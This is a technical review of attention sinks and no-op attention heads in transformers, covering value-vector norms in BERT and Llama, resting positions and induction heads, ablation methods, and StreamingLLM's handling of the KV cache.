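The right-hand side describes a head that always adds a fixed bias *c* and reads exactly zero from [SEP]. A head with a constant vector at its sink is therefore equivalent to a perfect no-op head plus a learned bias. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same property of softmax to show that changing a head's value bias shifts its output by the same vector at every position for every input.

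"Doing nothing" can thus mean either that a head adds no information about the text or that it leaves the residual stream unchanged. A constant, nonzero output adds no information but still changes the residual stream. If later layers have come to depend on that constant, deleting it would harm the model. Kobayashi and colleagues left BERT's separate output bias out of their measure because a fixed vector carries nothing from one token to another. A constant vector at [SEP] would carry nothing either, but their measure would count it. They also did not test whether the vector at [SEP] stays the same from text to text, so their results show only that it is short.

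Later studies differ on whether a small value vector at the sink matters. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as a shared bias that reaches all tokens. Rotating each head's output towards that vector, without changing the output's length, consistently improved performance. In pretrained image models, by contrast, Fesser and colleagues found that setting a sink's small value vector to zero, or replacing it with another sink's, changed little, while replacing it with an ordinary token's disrupted the model's final representations. For those sinks, the vector's small length seems to matter more than its exact content.

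Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, draw a related distinction between hard and soft attention switches in decoders. A "hard attention switch" outputs zero at some positions. They prove that a head is a hard switch if and only if it is a sink, under mild conditions that they checked in pretrained models. A "soft" switch may also let a position attend only to itself, so that the head changes the residual stream without bringing in anything from other tokens.

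### Residual connections and layer normalization

Whether an attention output counts as small depends on the size of the vector the model adds it to. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to the two steps that follow attention in BERT. The model first adds the layer's input to the attention output, then normalizes the sum. Given the mean and standard deviation of the sum, normalization acts on each term separately, so they could still split the result exactly into one contribution per token.

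They calculated a "mixing ratio", which compares what a position receives from other tokens with what it keeps of its own vector. The ratio is *m*/(*m* + *p*), where *m* is the norm of the contribution from all other positions and *p* is the norm of the position's own contribution. They also tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
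| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In both models, a position mostly keeps its own vector, even though almost all of its heads' attention goes to other positions. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the attention output is so much shorter than the input because the learned transformations shrink typical vectors and because heads give large weights to vectors that are already short. The ratio fell with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large.

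The mixing ratio suggests why no-ops might be common in BERT, although it does not test the no-op hypothesis directly because it counts a vector from [SEP] as context like any other. Most input tokens are unmasked and fit their context, so the model mainly has to preserve them. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was 19% to 30% for the placeholders for masked words, compared with 15% to 20% overall, so more context reached the positions where BERT had to predict a word. The analysis leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention layers, which also change the vectors.

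### Value vectors at the first token of decoders

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) made an early check on decoders in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*. They ran two sizes of GPT-2 on eight texts and found that many tokens that received little attention had much longer value vectors than tokens that received a lot. This resembles the pattern in BERT, but they pooled all tokens and did not report the first token separately.

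They also trained a GPT-2 model with all value vectors scaled to the same length, and it trained about as well as a standard one. The scaling took place before the output projection, which can still shrink one direction much more than another, so a head could still have a short *transformed* vector at the first token. The result therefore does not show that a decoder can do without a short vector at its sink.

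*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the median norm of the first token's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also took direction into account. They projected each token's weighted vector onto the layer's total attention output and expressed the result as a share of that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71% of the attention but supplied 14% of the output. In a 1B Llama model, the figures were 63% and 24%.

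As Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model, the model's predictions became steadily worse. Shrinking the vectors should have done little harm if they were merely an imperfect zero. They pointed slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Cirone hypothesize that the sink cancels the sum of many small, unwanted contributions that share a direction.

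For example, suppose the sink's vector has norm 0.4, the weighted average of the other vectors has norm 2, and the cosine between the two is −0.4. The output norm is 0.40 if the sink has all the weight, but only 0.33 if it has 90%, because the other vectors' contribution partly cancels the sink's. The head still adds little, as the no-op hypothesis predicts, but this is partly because the sink's vector points partly against the others, not only because it is short.

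Sinks in decoders do not always have small value vectors. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines image tokens that act as sinks in models that read both images and text. In models with full attention, these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output norm, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. Google's Gemma 4 has some layers in which a position can attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the text's own sink. In those layers, the image sinks had ordinary-sized value vectors, and removing their contribution substantially changed the output's direction.

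### Attention maps as explanations

An attention map shows only the weights, so a token can look important even when it adds almost nothing to a head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a German-to-English translation model, using the attention from the English text to the German to infer which words correspond. In the best layer, using the norms of the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone reduced the error against human annotations from 29.8% to 25.0%. One reason was that the end-of-sentence token often received large weights but had short vectors. Bricken and Pehlevan criticized several papers for interpreting weights without the value norms, including the original transformer paper and Vig's study of GPT-2. Cunningham and Cirone later ranked tokens by different measures in four decoders and set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero. Attention weights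 identified the important tokens least well, norms did better, and measures that also included direction did best. In this test, they left the sinks' value vectors intact. When they did not, the ranking by attention weight selected the sinks and the models' predictions collapsed immediately, so a model can need a token that contributes little to the output.

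## Resting positions in transformer circuits from 2021

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described attention heads that default to one token when no token in the text matches. They called this token a "default or resting position" and noted that its value vector is small. Unlike the BERT researchers, they came to the pattern while trying to find the algorithms inside small decoders by analysing circuits, which are groups of heads and other components that together perform one function. Their models had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and every text began with a special token.

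### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head has four learned matrices, but they affect the model only through two products. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the scores and the output are

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the part that determines where the head attends the QK circuit, and the part that determines what it writes the OV circuit. Once position *i* has given token *j* a certain weight, that token's effect on the output depends only on $x_j$ and $W_{OV}$.

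In a one-layer model, $x_j$ is little more than a fixed vector for the token, so each circuit is effectively a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 tokens. A resting position involves very few of these entries. The start token needs fairly high QK entries for every attending token and OV entries close to zero. These requirements don't restrict how the head treats pairs of ordinary words, so training can add a resting position to almost any head.

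QK entries can be compared only when they share an attending token, because softmax depends only on the differences between one position's scores. A single entry therefore can't show whether a head rests.

In a decoder, the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. If every text opens with the same start token, then at any given layer the vector at that position is the same in every text, and so is each head's value vector there. BERT has no causal mask, so its vector at [SEP] could be constant but doesn't have to be. In GPT-2, whose input normally opens with an ordinary word, the vector at the first position can vary with that word.

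### An induction head with and without a match

Elhage and colleagues' main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared. Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with one token per word. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came just before.
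2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches any position that comes right after an "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" fits.
3. The head attends to "Lovelace", and its OV circuit copies that token, which makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

If the text is instead "Ada Lovelace met Charles", no token follows an earlier "Charles", so no key matches. Elhage and colleagues write that induction heads then attend to the first token and "do nothing".

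The earlier four-token example shows how this looks in an attention map. A matching position has a score of 10, the start token has a score of 6, and all other tokens have a score of 0. The value vectors have norm 0.1 at the start token and 4 elsewhere.

| Position | Weight from second "Ada" | Weight × norm | Weight from "Charles" | Weight × norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.099 |
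| "Lovelace" | 0.982 | 3.93 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Each other word | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The two cases look alike from the weights alone, with 98% or 99% on one token. Multiplying each weight by the norm of its value vector shows that the largest contribution from "Charles" is about a fortieth of the largest from "Ada". This is why Elhage and colleagues scaled the weights this way in their attention maps.

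Induction heads still found the earlier copies when tested on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language can't help. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more quantitative check of the resting pattern in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In two-layer models that Redwood had studied, researchers replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference between the intact model and a model without the head. Also matching on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

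The result supports the description of the head as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the resting part. Testing that part separately would require a comparison with a rule that makes the head output exactly zero when there is no match. The missing quarter also means the head does something beyond exact matching and resting.

GPT-2's induction heads show the same attention pattern. A blog post titled *Attention sink* identified these heads using 25 random tokens repeated once, then ran the model on 128 tokens of ordinary text. All of them put most of their attention on the first token. The test used only one passage. Ordinary text also contains some repetition, so the result shows what these heads do most of the time, not specifically when there is nothing to copy.

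### What the two lines of research shared

Elhage and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues for weighting attention by norm, but say the approach was "also recently introduced" there, which suggests they arrived at it themselves. The two measures differ slightly in that Kobayashi and colleagues took the norm after the output projection, while Elhage and colleagues took the norm of the value vector before it. A head whose output projection shrinks the start token's vector would therefore look active in Elhage and colleagues' maps even though it writes little.

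The passage on resting positions cites no earlier work for the idea. It relies on the group's own decoders and on the steps of the induction circuit, which explain why "Charles" finds no match. Clark and colleagues could show that objects attend to verbs in head 8-10 but not how the head recognizes them. Elhage and colleagues say they followed the lead of earlier studies of attention heads but differed mainly in wanting a full account of the mechanism instead of a description of attention patterns. The observation that some heads have a fallback token with a small value vector therefore has two largely separate sources, one in encoders and one in decoders, and the measure connects them.

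*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) does not cite the earlier work on BERT by Clark and colleagues or Kobayashi and colleagues. It credits the no-op hypothesis to a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues on compressing transformers, and the finding that sinks have small value vectors to a 2024 paper.

### A Llama head that works on code

Guo and colleagues call a head "active" when it adds substantially to the residual stream and "dormant" when it adds very little. In Llama 2-7B, they found that head 25 in layer 16 is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends to the first token. When they set the head's value vectors to zero, the model's loss rose markedly on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia.

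This is better evidence for a no-op than the example sentences from BERT, because it measures the effect of removing the head in each state. But it covers only one head, which Guo and colleagues chose because the condition under which it switches is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also switch with context. "Code" and "prose" also describe whole documents, whereas an induction head can switch from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues examine a finer-grained case, a head in Google's Gemma that responds to apostrophes.

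To study switching token by token, Guo and colleagues built a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each text begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one follows the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". A feed-forward network can learn the letter-pair frequencies alone because they depend only on the current character, but copying requires an attention head to bring in information from another position.

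In a one-layer transformer with a single head, the head attended to the previous character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the smallest value norm. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, copying became worse than random guessing but the other predictions did not suffer, so in this model the head is a no-op at the positions where it rests.

### How training strengthens a resting position

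The toy model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Yet for thousands of steps afterwards, the start token's score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of the model. Let *s* be the start token's score at a non-trigger character, with all other scores at 0. Let *b* be the start token's value vector, *n* the number of characters and *u* the sum of their value vectors. The head then adds

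$$\frac{e^{s} b + u}{e^{s} + n}$$

The feed-forward network already predicts the next character correctly, so the best the head can do is add nothing. If *b* is zero, the unwanted part is *u* divided by *e^s* + *n*, and it shrinks as *s* rises. Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the pressure on *s* falls off as *e*^(−2*s*). Solving *ds*/*dt* ∝ *e*^(−2*s*) gives

$$s(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \log t$$

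The score never stops growing, but each further unit takes about 7.4 times as much training in total.

When the score *s* is large and fixed, training drives the value vector *b* towards a vector whose coordinates are all equal. In this model, each coordinate adds to the logit of one possible next character, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. With 64 characters and random starting values, the norm of *b* falls to about an eighth of its initial value. Guo and colleagues call the combined process "mutual reinforcement". A small value vector leads training to increase attention to the start token, and heavy attention to that token leads training to shrink its value vector further.

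The same analysis shows that a sink isn't necessary. If *b* equals −*e*^(−*s*)*u*, the start token cancels the other characters exactly, even when *s* is small. Guo and colleagues note that their theorem allows this, but that trained models end up with a large *s*. One likely reason is that *u* varies between actual texts, whereas the theorem assumes that each character appears equally often in every text. A fixed *b* can't cancel *u* in every text, but a large *s* works for any text.

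Sinks in large models often come with a third property, an unusually long vector in the residual stream at the sink token. This property is less closely tied to the other two. Among models trained on the toy task, those with one or two layers had sinks without the long vector, while those with three or more layers had the long vector too. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of one of these deeper models, the long vector disappeared, and the start token's scores and value norm in the next attention layer returned to ordinary levels. So the long vector helps produce the sink in that layer. But when they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual training algorithm, the sinks remained without the long vectors. They also report that replacing softmax with ReLU in attention removed all three properties in the toy setting.

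Guo and colleagues tested whether large models develop in the same way, using saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, up to training step 449,000. They examined layer 24 on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The share of attention on the first token and the periods rose quickly and settled between 0.9 and 1. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value norms of these tokens fell while the first token's score advantage grew. The length of the first token's residual vector increased roughly linearly throughout training.

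Attention and value norms move together over the same period, as mutual reinforcement predicts. This isn't proof, since both could be responding to some other change in training, and all of these curves come from one layer and one short text. Guo and colleagues consider the match with logarithmic growth inconclusive for OLMo. They did find that different attending tokens give the first token's key nearly identical scores, as the theory also predicts, so the threshold for leaving the resting position is about the same for every token.

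### Reading attention maps

Resting makes attention maps misleading. A head that rests most of the time seems to specialize in attending to the first token, although its function shows only when it attends elsewhere. Small weights can also matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the missing name should be "Mary". One of the 26 heads in their circuit is head 5.8. Apart from the start token, it attends most to the word that follows the first "John". That weight is below 0.1, but the head had a measurable effect on the prediction.

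Heavy attention to an uninformative word doesn't always mean that a head is resting. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for exploring attention heads, to examine a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 87% of its attention to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 8%. Attention to a decoder's first token can't be explained this way, because the causal mask prevents any head from writing information about later tokens there.

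Gradients can mislead too. Elhage and colleagues warn that when a head attends confidently to one token, softmax is saturated, and the gradient on that token's key is small. For a token with weight α, the derivative of the head's output with respect to its score is

$$\alpha (1 - \alpha)\,(v_{\text{token}} - \bar v_{\text{others}})$$

where the last term is the weighted average of the other tokens' projected value vectors. At a weight of 0.99, the factor in front is about 0.01. A method based on this gradient would rate the resting position as unimportant, even though removing the token would release the head's attention onto ordinary words.

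### Removing a head

Researchers often test what a head does by removing it, which is called ablation. The simplest method sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model might rely on the head's average output as "an implicit bias term". They found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead replaced each head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes only the part of the output that varies between texts.

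For heads that rest, the better kind of ablation depends on what they write at rest. Suppose a head rests at 90% of positions and writes the same vector of norm 4 at the other 10%. At rest, it writes either nothing or a constant vector that also has norm 4 and is orthogonal to the first. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes the head's output.

| Output at rest | Zeroing: change at rest | Zeroing: change when active | Averaging: change at rest | Averaging: change when active |
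| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Constant of norm 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Zeroing a head's output works well when the head's resting state is a true no-op, because it changes nothing at the positions where the head rests. Replacing the output with its average adds a faint copy of the head's active output at every position. If the head broadcasts a constant, however, zeroing disrupts every position, while averaging mostly preserves the constant. Damage from zeroing a head may therefore mean that the head had a function in that text, or only that the model depended on its constant. Wang and colleagues largely avoid the problem with averaging by computing a separate average for each sentence template and position, so if a head always rests at some position, its average there is its resting output.

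They also used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with different names. Both sentences begin with the same word, so the first token's value vectors are identical. If a head rests on that token equally strongly in both sentences, patching changes almost nothing, whether the head's resting output is zero or a large constant. Path patching is therefore well suited to finding heads that carry information about the names, but it can't reveal a constant that the model depends on.

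Heads also affect where later heads attend, so removing one head can make a later one attend to its resting position. Without the previous-token head, "Lovelace" no longer carries the information that "Ada" came before it, and the induction head finds no match. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, which includes these changes in attention, from a "pattern-preserving" one, which zeroes a head's output but keeps all later attention patterns unchanged. They report pattern-preserving ablations for their small models. In the Ada example, this method would leave the induction head attending to "Lovelace", so the damage would look smaller than in a full ablation.

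Removing a head may also do no harm because other heads compensate. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the correct name, and the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%. Similar compensation could in principle have contributed to Guo and colleagues' results on Wikipedia, but the head attended to the first token there, so resting is the simpler explanation.

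### Attribution and competition between tokens

More recent methods from Anthropic trace a prediction back through a large model's features, which are patterns in its internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a head contributes to the link between two features by multiplying its attention weight by the effect of its OV circuit. A token that receives a large attention weight but has an OV effect near zero therefore contributes little to the resulting graph of links between features. Unlike weighting by norm, this method also accounts for whether the head writes in a direction that matters for the later feature.

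Their earlier graphs held attention patterns fixed and did not explain why a head attended where it did. The newer method splits each attention score into interactions between features at the two positions. For example, in a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", relevant heads attend to "Sally" partly because features there mark the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

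But a position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain this competition between positions, and that finding out why a head did not attend elsewhere still takes manual inspection. The competition is most of the explanation for a resting head, which attends to the first token because every other token scores lower.

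In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. In preliminary experiments, they also found signs that where a head attends and what it moves are coupled in trained models. This is compatible with the separation Elhage and colleagues described, since training can coordinate two circuits that the architecture leaves independent. A resting position requires such coordination because the same token must have high attention scores and a small value vector, although the experiments did not examine this case specifically.

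In May 2026, Luger and colleagues left open the question of how often heads follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B". A head can implement this rule just by scoring A's keys higher than B's. An induction head that falls back on the start token is one example. Luger and colleagues had so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, and they note that this approach would miss any logic based on competition among keys.

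## StreamingLLM and the naming of attention sinks in 2023

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to let a language model read or write text indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory. They found that a decoder's predictions collapsed when they deleted the first tokens of a text from its memory. Unlike ablating a head, this left all of the model's heads in place.

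The StreamingLLM paper appeared in September 2023 and introduced the name "attention sink". In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a retrospective MIT Han Lab post from August 2025, Xiao traces the name to graph theory, where a sink is a node that other nodes point to but that points to no others. The analogy suits a decoder's first token, which can attend only to itself.

### Generating text with bounded memory

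A decoder generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to the keys and values of the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating these at every step, programs store them in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Xiao and colleagues calculated the cache's size for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. For every token, each head stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value at two bytes per number, which comes to 0.5 MB per token across all the heads. Four conversations of 32,000 tokens each would need 64 GB, more than four times the size of the model's weights.

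Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and the model's predictions deteriorate on longer texts even when there is enough memory.

Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of handling a long text. Dense attention keeps every token in the cache. Window attention keeps only the most recent tokens. Window attention with recomputation uses the same recent tokens but recalculates their keys and values at every step, as if the text began at the start of the window. StreamingLLM, the group's own method, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. In the table, *T* is the length of the text and *L* the size of the window. The perplexities are for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

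| Scheme | Cost of attention over the whole text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | grows with *T*² | 5,641 |
| Window | grows with *TL* | 5,158 |
| Window with recomputation | grows with *TL*² | close to StreamingLLM |
| StreamingLLM | grows with *TL* | 5.40 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

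$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that always spread its prediction evenly over *k* tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of *k*. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) is about 19% at a perplexity of 5.40 and about 0.02% at 5,158.

### What happens when the first tokens leave the cache

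The perplexities of 5,158 and 5.40 came from caches of the same size. The first cache held the last 1,024 tokens, and the second held the first four tokens and the last 1,020. In every model Xiao and colleagues tested, perplexity rose sharply as soon as the text outgrew the window and the first token dropped out.

To test whether the first tokens matter because of their meaning or their position, Xiao and colleagues replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, so they concluded that position matters more than meaning.

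A line break isn't an entirely neutral replacement, because line breaks, like periods, often become sinks elsewhere in a text, according to Su and colleagues. But Gu and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion using sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate (the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3) was 90% on random tokens and 92% on ordinary text.

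The attention weights explain much of the damage. Xiao and colleagues measured how much attention the 4,096th token of a text gives to the first token in Llama-2-7B. Except in the two lowest layers, the average over heads was often more than half. Removing the first token removes its term from the denominator of the softmax formula, and every remaining weight grows by the same factor:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

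In the earlier four-token example, evicting the sink raises each content token's weight about 135-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.33. But if one content token matches, evicting the sink only raises that token's weight from 0.98 to almost 1. Eviction therefore mainly harms heads that were putting most of their attention on the sink.

A real window holds about a thousand tokens, so their value vectors partly cancel. But Cunningham and Cirone found an average cosine of 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and with that cosine the average of a thousand vectors of norm 4 still has a norm of about 1.8. Many heads add such unwanted vectors to the residual stream. The model then calculates the next layer's keys and values from the disturbed stream and caches them too.

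Guan and colleagues had produced a similar effect in BERT by forcing heads to attend evenly to all tokens. Eviction is harder to interpret because it also removes the sink's value vector. Cunningham and Cirone found that shrinking that vector alone worsens predictions. The collapse therefore shows that Llama 2 depends on its first tokens, but not that it can do without their value vectors. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the value vectors.

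Recomputation also drops the first tokens, but it works, probably because it creates a new sink. Under plain window attention, the oldest token in the cache keeps the key and value that the model calculated when the token was in the middle of the text. With recomputation, the model processes this token as the first one and calculates a first token's key and value for it.

### The StreamingLLM algorithm

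StreamingLLM avoids the recomputation by never discarding the original sink. It needs no further training and works as follows:

1. Keep the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. Keep the keys and values of the most recent tokens, and drop the oldest of these whenever a new one arrives.
3. Number all tokens by their place in the cache, not by their place in the original text.
4. Calculate attention over the cache as usual and generate the next token.

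The third step deals with the limit on length by using positions in the cache, so no distance is ever larger than the cache. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. The algorithm numbers these eight tokens 0 to 7, closing the gap that tokens 4 and 5 left. With the original numbers, the sink would be a million positions away after a million tokens, a distance that never occurred in training.

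Renumbering is possible because Llama 2, Falcon and Pythia use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle set by its position, so the score depends on the distance between the two. StreamingLLM stores the keys before rotation and rotates them at each step. MPT instead lowers each score in proportion to distance, which is even easier to adjust. The method does not suit GPT-2 in the same way because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, so the stored keys and values already contain it.

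Xiao and colleagues ran ten models from these four families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 4 million tokens of books, and perplexity stayed stable throughout. The text was almost a thousand times as long as each of Llama 2's training texts. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token than the window with recomputation and used about as much memory. This speed advantage grows with the size of the window, but it doesn't extend to plain window attention, which is also fast.

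The difference also appeared when Xiao and colleagues joined questions from ARC, a school science benchmark, into one long stream and had chat versions of Llama 2 answer them in turn. On ARC's easier set, the 70-billion-parameter model got 91.37% right with StreamingLLM, 91.29% when it received each question separately, and 0.12% with plain window attention.

### How many initial tokens a model needs

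Xiao and colleagues chose to keep four initial tokens after trying several numbers. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. The total cache size is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| Initial tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
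| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues write that keeping one or two initial tokens doesn't fully restore performance, and that models typically learn to use several tokens as sinks. Their results support this only for Llama-2-7B. The other three models do at least as well with one token as with four, and Pythia-12B does slightly better with one.

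"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" suggests that models use several sinks because their training texts did not all begin with the same token. Even Llama 2's training chunks mostly began with an arbitrary token, despite its beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In the paper's training experiments, a small model that always saw the same dedicated sink token at the start needed only that one. But the paper applies this explanation to all the models it tested, so it doesn't explain why only Llama-2-7B benefits from more than one token.

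The first row varies just as much between models. Losing the initial tokens multiplied perplexity by about 350 in Llama-2-7B but by only about 1.5 in Falcon-7B. All four models predict worse without their first token, but the collapse that made StreamingLLM well known is an extreme case.

### What the model forgets

StreamingLLM lets a model keep generating text indefinitely but does not give it a longer memory. Xiao and colleagues wrote "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context" in their conference slides for the paper. A model can have low perplexity even when it has lost access to earlier text, because recent text is enough to predict most words.

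Xiao and colleagues built a test, StreamEval, to show the forgetting. The model reads a stream of lines, each 23 tokens long, and regularly answers a question about an earlier line. They tested a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had adapted to contexts of 32,000 tokens, and varied the distance between the question and the line containing its answer. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

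| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 tokens | Cache of 4,096 tokens | Cache of 16,384 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 460 tokens | 85.80 | 84.60 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30 | 77.15 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 tokens | 0 | 61.60 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 tokens | 0 | 0 | 46.90 |
| 13,800 tokens | 0 | 0 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy falls to zero once the answer has left the cache. This wasn't guaranteed, because tokens still in the cache may have attended to the answer before it was evicted, and their stored vectors could carry a trace of it. Evidently the model couldn't use any such trace for this task.

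The table also shows that these models do not always make good use of the text in a larger cache. When the answer is only 460 tokens back, accuracy drops from 85.80% with the smallest cache to 77.65% with the largest. Similarly, MPT-7B had a perplexity of 14.12 with a cache of 256 tokens and 14.99 with 2,048.

Four initial tokens also aren't enough when the start of a text contains something important, such as an instruction. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 11.6 when StreamingLLM kept four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones. Cutting each text down to its first and last 1,750 tokens gave a score of 18.7. StreamingLLM scored 18.2 when it kept 1,750 tokens from each end.

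### Does visibility explain the choice of the first token?

Xiao and colleagues argue that a head has surplus attention to place because softmax weights must sum to one, and that the surplus goes to the initial tokens because all later positions can see them, which makes them easier to train as sinks. The cache experiments test neither claim, since they show what a trained model depends on but not how training produced that dependence.

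The visibility argument rules out many candidates, since a token halfway through a text cannot be an attention sink for the first half, but it hardly distinguishes between the early tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,048 positions can attend to the first token, 2,047 to the second and 2,039 to the tenth. The first token's advantage over the tenth is less than half a percent, while its share of the attention is usually many times larger. MIT Han Lab suggests that training amplifies a small initial bias, which could explain the difference. The second position can attend only to the first token and itself, which would favour the first token from the start.

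Gu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained their own models, with about 60 million parameters, and changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens. The same number of positions could then attend to each token, except those near the end of the text, so the first token lost its numerical advantage. A sink still formed on the first token for the positions that could attend to it. Later positions typically had no sink on the oldest token in their window, although it was the first token they could attend to. Very small windows prevented sinks altogether.

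They also moved the sink without changing which tokens can attend to which. When they put random tokens in the first two places of every training text, the sink shifted to the second token. The sink rate was 14% for the second token and 2% for the first, compared with 18% for the first token in the unaltered model. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink appeared on that token.

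Gu and colleagues also let the first five tokens attend to one another freely and did not train the model to predict them. One of the five became the sink, but not always the first. In these decoders, visibility to later tokens kept the sink near the beginning, and the training data and task helped determine which token there became the sink.

In an appendix to the StreamingLLM paper, Xiao and colleagues show attention maps of the encoder BERT-base for a single sentence. In most layers, [SEP] receives a disproportionate share of the attention. The visibility argument cannot explain this, because BERT has no causal mask and [SEP] is exactly as visible as every other token, including [CLS] in first position.

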